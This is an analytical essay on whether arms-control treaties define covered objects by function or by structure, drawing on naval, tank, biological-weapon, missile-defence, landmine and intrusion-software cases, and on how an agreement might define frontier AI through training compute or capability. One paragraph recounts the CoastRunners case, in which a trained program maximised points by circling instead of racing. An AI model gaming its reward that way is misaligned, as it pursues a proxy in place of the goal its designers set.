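# Defining covered objects by function or by structure in international agreements, and how to define frontier AI

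## What a treaty definition has to do

Governments make international agreements to ban, cap or supervise things such as missiles, nerve agents and warships, and a growing number of proposals would do the same for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Each agreement has to define the thing it restricts, called the covered object. This definition determines what inspectors count and what governments may keep building. A functional definition identifies the object by its purpose or abilities. A structural definition identifies it by its physical or technical features or by how it was made, using measures such as weight, calibre, chemical structure or the amount of computation used to make an AI model. Many treaties combine the two.

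Tanks have been defined by purpose, capability and weight. In 1932 governments met in Geneva, under the League of Nations, for the Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments. On 22 April one of its commissions resolved to look for weapons "whose character is the most specifically offensive". The British government set out its view of tanks that July, in a statement in Hansard (1932), the record of Parliament. It agreed that states should give up "specifically offensive" weapons, which is a test of purpose. It exempted light tanks because their thin armour and limited ability to cross trenches made them unfit to assault strong defences, which is a test of capability. It set the weight limit at 20 tons.

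These tests do not cover the same machines. Hugh Gibson, acting chairman of the American delegation, reported in a telegram of 31 May that the British wanted to treat every armed and armoured vehicle over 25 tons as offensive. The French replied that only tanks of about 70 tons could attack permanent fortifications, so only those should count. Both delegations accepted the word "offensive" and could name a weight, but they had different capabilities in mind. The technical experts failed even to separate tanks from armoured cars. Gibson passed on a colonel's explanation that the experts were protecting their governments' positions. By the colonel's account, Britain feared limits on its lighter vehicles, and the powers defeated in 1918 wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties had denied them. A week later the land committee admitted that it could not agree on whether any single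 land weapon was offensive, according to the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932). Nearly sixty years passed before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, combined a description of the battle tank's role and firepower with a minimum weight and gun calibre.

### Purpose, capability and structure

Purpose and capability are both functional tests, but they can classify the same machine differently. NATO and the Eastern group of states disagreed over which to apply to aircraft during the CFE negotiations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, NATO proposed a capability test, under which any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions was a combat aircraft. The Eastern states wanted to sort aircraft by mission. They argued that the treaty should leave out defensive interceptors and combat aircraft in use as trainers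 because these did not support ground forces. The Soviet Union also wanted to leave out 500 land-based aircraft that it had moved from ground to naval units. NATO worried that missions were easy to reassign. Naval insignia on a fighter's tail proved little about how its owner would use it in a war, and an exclusion by mission would sanction a "legal hiding place".

The agreed definition was based mostly on capability. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) covers aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets", includes reconnaissance and electronic-warfare versions of the same aircraft, and exempts only primary trainers. A separate political declaration capped the naval aircraft at 430 for each group of states and 400 for any one country.

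Purpose is sometimes the better test. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. A capability test would cover every waterworks, so the two uses can only be distinguished by what the owner wants the gas for. It is harder to claim a peaceful purpose for a bomber.

Structural definitions also differ in whether they measure the object or how it was made. An inspector can weigh a tank years after it left the factory, but an object's history is harder to establish. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, and an inspector cannot reliably tell from the file alone how much computation the developer used to make it. A limit on that computation therefore depends on honest records or on someone monitoring the hardware while the model is being made.

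### Rules, standards and the errors they make

Legal theorists have long argued over a related choice, between standards and rules. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in which "Drive safely" is a standard and "Speed Limit 55" is a rule. Some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some below it is dangerous, but the limit is still worth having because people can follow it and police can enforce it consistently.

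A speed limit is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the property the lawmaker cares about. A proxy can be over-inclusive, covering harmless things, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. The article illustrates both with H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. The rule is over-inclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. It is under-inclusive if its purpose is to keep out loud music, because people can bring in loudspeakers without a vehicle.

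A treaty drafter faces a harder trade-off than a park authority. A broad standard can cover machines not yet invented, but each government will read it in its own favour, and states seldom give a court the power to overrule them. A precise rule lets rivals check one another, but it misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. A definition can also be so broad that it excludes nothing. Before the Geneva conference, delegates to a League preparatory commission offered lists of "armaments" that included pigs, fogs and birth rates. The commission then settled on the formula "Armaments are armaments", according to TIME's *The League of Nations Weasel Words*.

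Functional definitions tend to be standards and structural ones tend to be rules, but there are exceptions. A missile's range is a functional property, yet a limit in kilometres is as firm a rule as a limit on weight. Drafters can also start with standards and add rules later. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe framework conventions, which begin with loosely specified obligations and add detail through later protocols. They favour one for AI, but only if it includes specific obligations from the outset where states already agree, because many earlier framework conventions achieved little.

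### How a proxy stops serving its rule

The Institute's article uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy that fails to advance the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points instead of for its place in the race. The program scored highest by driving in tight circles, repeatedly picking up the same bonuses and crashing into other boats. AI researchers would call winning the race the ideal specification, collecting points the design specification, and the boat's circling the revealed specification. The article matches these to a legal rule's purpose, its text, and the effect of the text once officials and courts have interpreted and enforced it.

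Sometimes a rival designs around the proxy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade its parties to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. On the article's reading, an object that has not completed a circuit is not "in orbit", so the missile complied with the treaty. It could also evade the American early-warning system. The United States extended its warning network, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

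Other proxies rest on a wrong guess about the future. The US Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 with digital tape recorders in mind and left out recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from hard drives, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the player, while admitting that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Nevada's 2011 definition of an autonomous vehicle was too broad. It covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace the law.

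The closest case to AI is the American export control on supercomputers, whose history the Institute's article covers over fifteen years. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then raised it three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, although no threshold could have worked by then because a machine's speed no longer indicated the danger of exporting it.

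Every case in the article is a failure, so the collection is much better evidence of how proxies fail than of how often they do. Most of the cases come from American domestic law, where a legislature can repeal its own mistake, as Nevada's did, whereas parties to a treaty need one another's consent. The article's remedies are sensible but modest. It recommends avoiding proxies where the rule can do without them, writing the purpose into the text, scheduling reviews and giving officials the power to update quickly, but concedes that little empirical evidence exists on whether purpose clauses work. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, expresses more doubt about replacing measures that no longer work one at a time, since any measure degrades once people optimise for it. It argues for oversight that can detect when its own instruments are failing.

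*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and traces that view from the printing press to generative AI. Its warning against haste is fair for new statutes, but it applies less to revising a threshold already in a treaty, because the threshold becomes outdated whether or not it was wise to adopt it.

### How governments read the words

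When parties dispute a definition, the starting point is Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and annexes, and the interpreter also takes account of later agreements and settled practice among the parties. Villiger (2009) explains in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* that a word may have several ordinary meanings, and that these can change over time unless the parties meant to freeze them. Good faith rules out an excessively literal reading, but an interpreter may not use the treaty's purpose to rewrite the text, which only the parties together can do. Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. A definitions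 article is the clearest way to show that intention, and it also lets drafters invent a term, as the CFE negotiators did with "armoured combat vehicle".

### What there is to define in AI

"Frontier AI" needs a special meaning of this kind because the phrase has no agreed legal definition. People use it loosely for the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. A drafter's options depend on how developers make these models.

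A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, across trillions of tokens, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as a proof or a programming job, a checker scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Computation still matters after training, because users can get better results from the same model by letting it work longer on a problem, running many copies at once or giving it tools such as a web browser.

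Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rough estimate for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. This is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. The old supercomputer controls measured operations per second, which is a speed. Legislators have already drawn lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

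An agreement could define a training run, a model, a system, a cluster of chips, a developer or a kind of conduct. A training run has a beginning and an end, and its developer can estimate the compute in advance. A model is the product of the run, and anyone who holds the file can copy or alter it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how California's legislature handled this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The final text had a separate clause for models made by further training of a covered one. A system is a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards, so the same model can be part of both a harmless system and a dangerous one. A cluster of chips is a physical object in a building, which makes it the easiest of these to find, though the same chips can do many other jobs. An agreement could identify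 developers by size or spending, and the conduct it covers could include starting a large run without notice or publishing a model's parameters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used several of these at once. It placed reporting duties on companies that were developing certain models or showing an intent to, and required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for both models and clusters.

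For any of these objects, the drafter still has to choose a test. *Legal Considerations* compares tests based on technical inputs such as compute, on capabilities, on risk, on how well regulators understand a model, and on the setting in which people use it. Compute is the easiest to measure, but it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and a rule that relies on a proxy for a proxy is especially likely to diverge from its purpose. Testing capability directly removes one proxy, but evaluators can generally measure what a model can do only once it exists. An agreement that aims to stop a dangerous training run before it starts therefore has to rely on a forecast or on something else that inspectors can count beforehand.

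## Treaties that define by purpose or effect

The best argument for defining an object by its purpose or effect is that the definition can cover things nobody has invented yet. It also sets no technical threshold for governments to stay just under. Suppose a treaty banned stocks of anthrax above ten kilograms. A government could keep nine and, because bacteria multiply, grow far more from a single vial within weeks. A ban on holding anthrax for anything but peaceful purposes would apply to any amount. Governments have defined germ weapons, missile defences, landmines and hacking tools this way, with mixed results.

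### The Biological Weapons Convention phrase by phrase

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. By April 2026 it had 190 parties, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Article I, set out on the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, defines what the treaty bans without naming any disease.

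The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain the covered objects. "In any circumstances" rules out keeping biological weapons for retaliation. Many states had reserved the right to retaliate with such weapons when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned only use. The Convention's ban starts at development, so it doesn't cover basic research.

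The Biological Weapons Convention covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as ricin from castor beans, but chemists can synthesise some of them. President Nixon had renounced toxin weapons in 1970 however they were made, and the treaty's wording likewise includes synthesised toxins. The phrase "whatever their origin" could be read as applying only to toxins. The parties removed that doubt at a review conference in 2006, when they declared that the convention covers "all naturally or artificially created or altered" agents (United Nations, 2011). Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take account of later agreements like this one, so the parties didn't have to amend the treaty.

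This breadth has mattered because biology has changed so much. Scientists reported the first genetically engineered bacteria in 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists later worries, including a mousepox virus that researchers accidentally made more virulent and a virus that others assembled from mail-order gene sequences and a recipe on the internet. In August 2026 the chair of a BWC working group pointed to reports of scientists using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. Article I applied to each of these agents as soon as it existed. A treaty that listed pathogens would have needed the parties' consent to add each one.

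The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes. The peaceful purposes it names are prophylactic, which includes making vaccines, and protective, which includes testing masks and detectors. Under the quantity test, a hospital can justify a few vials of botulinum toxin, because clinics inject billionths of a gram to relax muscles, but a kilogram would have no medical use. The type test covers agents in a form that suits only a weapon, such as anthrax spores dried and milled to lodge in the lungs. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a version of it. Because the ban depends on "justification", an accuser can point to a stock that no peaceful activity explains without having to prove what its owner was planning.

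The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use these agents "for hostile purposes" or in war. It makes no exceptions based on quantity or for protective work.

### One culture, two legal statuses

A purpose test is hard to verify, as Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention illustrates. It gave each party nine months to destroy its stocks or divert them "to peaceful purposes" (text published by Kenya's interior ministry, 2024). A vaccine institute could take over a weapons laboratory's cultures, and the same vials would become lawful with no change to their contents. An inspector can identify the bacterium in a vial but has to infer its purpose from the surroundings, such as the size of the fermenters, the presence of milling machines or a vaccine plant that ships no vaccine.

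The Soviet Union exploited this ambiguity. It helped to write the convention and then ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. In the late 1990s the US Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. US officials disagreed over whether a protective purpose could justify building a weapon, because the second paragraph of Article I has no exception for such purposes.

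The convention has no inspection system to settle such questions. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine. The two sides largely agreed that the laboratories existed and had American support, but disputed their purpose. Russia's proposal for an investigation received two votes out of fifteen.

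CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. That is plausible, but armies also had practical reasons to dislike weapons that take days to work and can infect their own troops. The Soviet programme is stronger evidence about the definition itself, which covered everything Biopreparat did but gave other governments no way to find out about it.

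### The protocol of 2001 and the current talks

In the 1990s, governments tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a protocol for this purpose. Its mandate allowed it to consider "objective criteria" such as lists of agents and threshold quantities. Russia pressed for these. Western governments worried that a list written to guide inspectors would come to replace Article I, and that anything missing from the list would seem lawful.

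By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, receive visits to them, and accept investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft and told the group that further changes could not make it acceptable. American officials argued that equipment for making a weapon can also make vaccines, so visits would rarely expose a violation but would put commercial secrets and biodefence work at risk. The protocol's supporters replied that inspections could be useful without proving anyone's purpose, because a government that has to declare a plant and explain it to visitors finds it harder to hide a weapons programme there.

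The American objection was real, but the Bush administration was also hostile to several other treaties at the time, so the definition alone does not explain the collapse. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, with a final declaration that its president described as 95% ready.

Verification returned to the agenda only at the 2022 review conference, whose president, Leonardo Bencini, later spoke of breaking a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript. That conference set up the present working group, whose aims are modest. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a further working group to develop verification measures, including on-site checks and mandatory declarations. The new group would report to the review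 conference that CBW Events expects in 2032, unless states call a special conference sooner.

Delegations have struggled to agree even on this. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) recounts that the December 2025 session closed without adopting a report. In August 2026 the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding", and delegations disagreed over what the future group should discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, they accepted a Dutch diplomat's compromise that followed the structure of Article I, written in 1972, with one item on prohibited activities, one on agents and quantities, and one on equipment and means of delivery.

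By the end of that session, the working group had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group decides by consensus, and any state can withdraw its provisional agreement if the whole report fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on transfers of biological materials and technology remain among the most contested subjects. Bencini has warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*.

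### What counted as a missile defence

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Each feared that a rival with a working missile defence would be tempted to strike first, or would force it to build more missiles to overcome that defence. The treaty therefore banned a defence of national territory and allowed only a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land.

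Article II of the ABM Treaty, in the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an ABM system by its job, which is to stop strategic ballistic missiles, or parts of them, in flight. It describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An interceptor counted if it was built and deployed for an ABM role, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The testing criterion was useful because each side could watch the other's missile tests from outside its borders but could only guess at a designer's intentions.

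The criterion still left room for argument. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which could have been a test in an ABM mode. But the Soviet delegation had stated in May 1972 that the treaty did not limit non-ABM radars used for range safety or instrumentation, as the Federation of American Scientists records in its collection of the parties' understandings. The Soviet government relied on that exception when the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum for disputes over the treaty. The activity stopped soon afterwards, and neither government had to concede the point.

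A much larger dispute concerned weapons that did not exist in 1972. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles. Agreed Statement D covered future systems "based on other physical principles" with components that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone created such systems, the parties would discuss specific limits on them. Article V separately banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* reprinted both passages in October 1985 because their meaning had just become a political question.

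President Reagan had announced a missile defence research programme in 1983, and its most ambitious designs put lasers and other beam weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supported this reading by arguing that "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the technology of 1972, so Article V banned rockets in space but not lasers. He argued that the negotiators would not have needed Agreed Statement D if Article II already covered lasers, and that the Soviet negotiators had never clearly accepted a ban on developing future technologies.

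Several of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed, including the delegation's head, Gerard Smith, and its legal adviser, John Rhinelander. They read the treaty as defining a system by its function, countering strategic missiles, and the list as giving the components that performed that function at the time. On this reading, Article V banned any space-based system, whatever its technology. Agreed Statement D was needed because the treaty allowed some fixed, land-based defences, and without it a party might have deployed lasers at those sites with no agreed limit on them.

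The negotiators' reading is the better one. It gives meaning to the word "currently" and to every clause, while Sofaer's would have let either side build the territorial defence that Article I prohibited, provided it used lasers. The United States eventually settled on the negotiators' reading too. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz said that the programme would stay within the traditional interpretation, though he considered the broader one justified. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and the Senate's hearings of 1972 and rejected the broader reading in 1987. Congress then refused to pay for tests that depended on it, and the Clinton administration formally abandoned the broader reading in 1993.

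The episode began because the drafters attached a list of components to a functional definition, which let lawyers argue that the list was complete. Article I of the BWC has no such list and includes the words "whatever their origin", so it leaves much less room for that argument.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the turn to numbers

A radar that gives early warning of an attack can also help to guide interceptors. The parties allowed new early-warning radars only along their borders and facing outward, so that they could not support a defence of the interior, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains. They also set a number. Agreed Statement F limited the potential of large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically:

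potential = average emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres) ≤ 3 million

An antenna of 300 square metres could therefore emit an average of 10,000 watts. The limit had exceptions, including one for radars that tracked objects in outer space.

In 1983 American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Nobody disputed its position or seriously doubted that it would exceed the limit. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. American officials answered with structural evidence. The building closely resembled known early-warning radars, and its antenna pointed at an angle suited to spotting missiles. American congressmen visited the unfinished site in 1987. In October 1989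 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

The argument had lasted six years because the treaty's numerical limit had an exception that depended on purpose. Inspection of the structure did most to undermine the Soviet explanation, but the dispute ended only when Moscow changed its policy.

In the 1990s the parties had to decide which defences against shorter-range missiles the ABM Treaty permitted. The Gulf War had made Scud missiles a practical concern, and the United States was developing faster interceptors to stop them. The treaty barred both sides from giving non-ABM missiles the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, in NTI's summary, and from testing them in an ABM mode. But an interceptor that can hit a missile launched from 3,000 kilometres away may also have some chance of hitting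 one launched from another continent, so the word "capability" did not separate the two kinds of defence.

In 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics agreed on numerical limits for missile interceptors. An interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second was lawful if its owner never tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. The definition was still functional because these figures measured performance, but each side could check much of it by watching tests. The agreement was weaker on interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second, the ones most likely to threaten strategic missiles. The parties applied the same limits to the targets used to test these interceptors and banned basing the interceptors in space, but left each government to judge whether its own systems complied.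 The target limits also applied only to testing, and an interceptor that has never been tested against a fast target may still be able to hit one.

President Clinton never submitted the 1997 agreements to the Senate, and they did not enter into force. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because it wanted a national missile defence. By then it objected to the prohibition itself, so a clearer definition would not have saved the treaty.

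### Landmines and the person who steps on them

Purpose is easier to judge when the object's construction reveals it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, as quoted in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and which will disable, wound or kill people. The definition does not specify size, material or weight of explosive. A 1996 protocol had said "primarily designed", but the 1997 negotiators dropped "primarily", which would have let a government keep a mine by claiming that its main target was something else.

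The ban sets no technical specification for mines, and a paper by the ICRC (2019) points out that its definition does not distinguish manufactured mines from improvised ones. A home-made bomb therefore counts if a footstep sets it off. The same weapon can also be banned or allowed depending on how it is triggered. *Types of landmine*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describes directional mines, which throw metal fragments one way. Some of them work either with a tripwire or on a soldier's command. The treaty bans these mines when they are used with a tripwire, because the victim sets them off, but not when a soldier decides when to fire.

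The disputes concern anti-vehicle mines. Under the treaty, such a mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine. But some anti-vehicle mines have fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off by accident. The ICRC (2006) collected governments' positions on these. Australia classified them by "the function of the munition" and considered them banned, and Austria also treated them as covered. Britain, France and others have held that the treaty does not apply to anti-vehicle mines at all. The disagreement is about the meaning of "designed", which can refer to the designer's intended target or to how the finished fuse behaves.

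Australia's reading of the mine treaty is more practical because an engineer can measure the force that sets off a mine's fuse. An engineer cannot test a vial of bacteria this way. A functional definition is therefore easier to enforce when the function depends on a physical feature that can be measured, such as a mine's trigger.

### Software that attackers and defenders share

Hacking tools are closer to bacteria. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 member states in 2013, coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its decisions are not binding, and each member applies them through its own law. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, campaigners found that repressive governments had used Western surveillance software against dissidents. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* traces the controls added in 2013 to this discovery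 and to pressure on the British and French governments. The controls were aimed at companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

The drafters defined "intrusion software" by what it does. The term covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or changed data or made a program run instructions from outside. The controls applied to systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They did not apply to intrusion software itself because every specimen is different and any infected computer that crossed a border could have been an export violation, according to slides published by the Singapore government.

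Defenders do these things too. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code that exploits it, to prove that the danger is real, and sends the code to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is abroad, sending it could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Just Security warned that regulators would struggle to restrict FinFisher without also restricting information about vulnerabilities and even programs that update automatically.

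The US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control in May 2015 and received a "deluge" of critical comments, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). The US government then decided not to apply the control and promised to seek its deletion, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. Other members kept the control. Italy withdrew HackingTeam's general export licence in 2016, so governments could at least use export law against one of the companies they had in mind.

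The members amended the control in December 2017. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported that the restrictions on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and that the list now defines both terms. The drafters' original capability test covered too much, so they narrowed it by adding exceptions for purpose. This helped researchers, although a spyware seller can also describe its work as incident response. Bill Wright of the security company Symantec called the changes good progress but told CyberScoop that the definition of intrusion software was still far too broad. The United States finally adopted the controls in a rule published in 2021. The rule lets companies export many of these tools without a licence unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use them on a computer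 system without its owner's permission.

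## Treaties that define by measurable features

A tank's weight is quick to check, but governments can argue for decades about what a rival intends to do with a laboratory or a piece of software. If a treaty covers warships above a certain tonnage, a naval architect knows before construction begins whether a new ship will count. An inspector can confirm this by measuring the ship, without having to judge the owner's plans. If a government breaks the rule, its accuser can show the measurement to allies who might otherwise dismiss the charge as political.

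The drawback is that anyone who knows the limit can build right up to it. Drafters have faced this problem since the 1920s, and some of their remedies worked.

### Cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 ended a battleship race between the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It capped each navy's tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and limited new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The treaty therefore had to distinguish capital ships from lesser warships. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, "whose displacement exceeds 10,000 tons" or that carries a gun of more than 8 inches. The definition does not mention what the ships are for.

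Even a ship's weight needed a definition, because each navy measured it differently. The treaty introduced "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, because their ships could carry more oil without it counting toward the tonnage limits.

Below the line, a navy could build as many cruisers as it could afford. Britain had recently built cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns and wanted to keep them, which helps explain why the line was set there. The upper limit soon became the standard size. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* (2020) describes a competition in "treaty cruisers", ships of the full 10,000 tons with several 8-inch guns. No admiral wanted a 7,000-ton cruiser that might have to fight a 10,000-ton one, so the limit probably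 made cruisers bigger.

Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit, but the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect them. In 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which went to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. British officers there worked out that she was too heavy. The definition made the breach easy to recognise, but the officers could examine the ship only because of the accident.

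The treaty also left a gap for small carriers. It defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", so smaller carriers did not count towards a navy's carrier tonnage. Japan, which had a carrier allowance of 81,000 tons, began building the Ryujo in 1929 as a carrier of about 8,000 tons to exploit this gap.

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 closed the gap by dropping the displacement threshold. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covers any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Under the treaty, a flight deck over part of a cruiser's length did not make the ship a carrier, but such decks were allowed on no more than a quarter of a navy's permitted cruiser tonnage. A third naval treaty, signed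 in London in 1936 and reproduced in Papers Past, a New Zealand digital archive, relaxed the requirement of exclusive design to "designed or adapted primarily".

The 1930 treaty also tried to end the cruiser race between the United States, Britain and Japan. It divided cruisers at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and gave each group its own tonnage limit. It allowed the United States eighteen ships with larger guns, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. All three navies then built large cruisers with many smaller guns. Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, so an inspector measuring them in 1935 would have correctly placed the ships in the smaller-gun group. But the measurement would not have shown that the designers meant the navy to replace the turrets with 8-inch ones, which it did in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed.

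The 1936 naval treaty left a gap between the permitted sizes of new cruisers and new capital ships. According to the text reproduced in Papers Past, new cruisers could not exceed 8,000 tons, and new capital ships with large guns had to displace at least 17,500 tons until 1943. A navy could no longer get around the cruiser limit by building a slightly larger ship, because that was also illegal. The idea was good, but Japan had already left the talks, and war began within four years.

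### What counts as a tank

The CFE treaty of 1990 contains an agreed definition of a tank, which the Geneva conference of 1932 never reached. The text kept by the Federation of American Scientists describes a well-protected vehicle with heavy firepower and high cross-country mobility, then gives criteria that an inspector can check. A battle tank runs on tracks, weighs "at least 16.5 metric tonnes" unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through 360 degrees. Wheeled vehicles that entered service later would also count if they met the other criteria. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, so an owner cannot change a vehicle's category by emptying it.

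The 16.5-tonne weight limit for tanks worked better than the naval limits because it was far below the weight of the main tanks of 1990, which was roughly 40 to 60 tonnes. To get under it, an army would have had to give up most of the armour that made a tank useful, whereas a cruiser designer lost very little by keeping to 10,000 tons.

The treaty also covered vehicles that narrowly failed the tank test. It defined a "heavy armament combat vehicle" as one that has a gun of at least 75 millimetres and weighs at least 6 tonnes, but is neither a tank nor a troop carrier. The category included light tanks such as the Soviet PT-76. It also included the ISU-152, a Soviet vehicle from the Second World War that weighed about 46 tonnes but had no turret, so its gun could not turn full circle. Each of the two groups of states could have 20,000 tanks but only 1,500 heavy armament combat vehicles, so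 reducing a tank's weight to 16 tonnes would have moved it into a category with a much lower limit.

Inspectors rarely needed to weigh anything, because the parties had also listed every existing type by name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) names the American M-1, the German Leopard 2, the Soviet T-72 and dozens of others, and counts "all models and versions" of each. The parties exchanged photographs of each type from the side, front and top, with a striped gauge for scale. A party that brought a new type into service had to notify the others and supply the same data.

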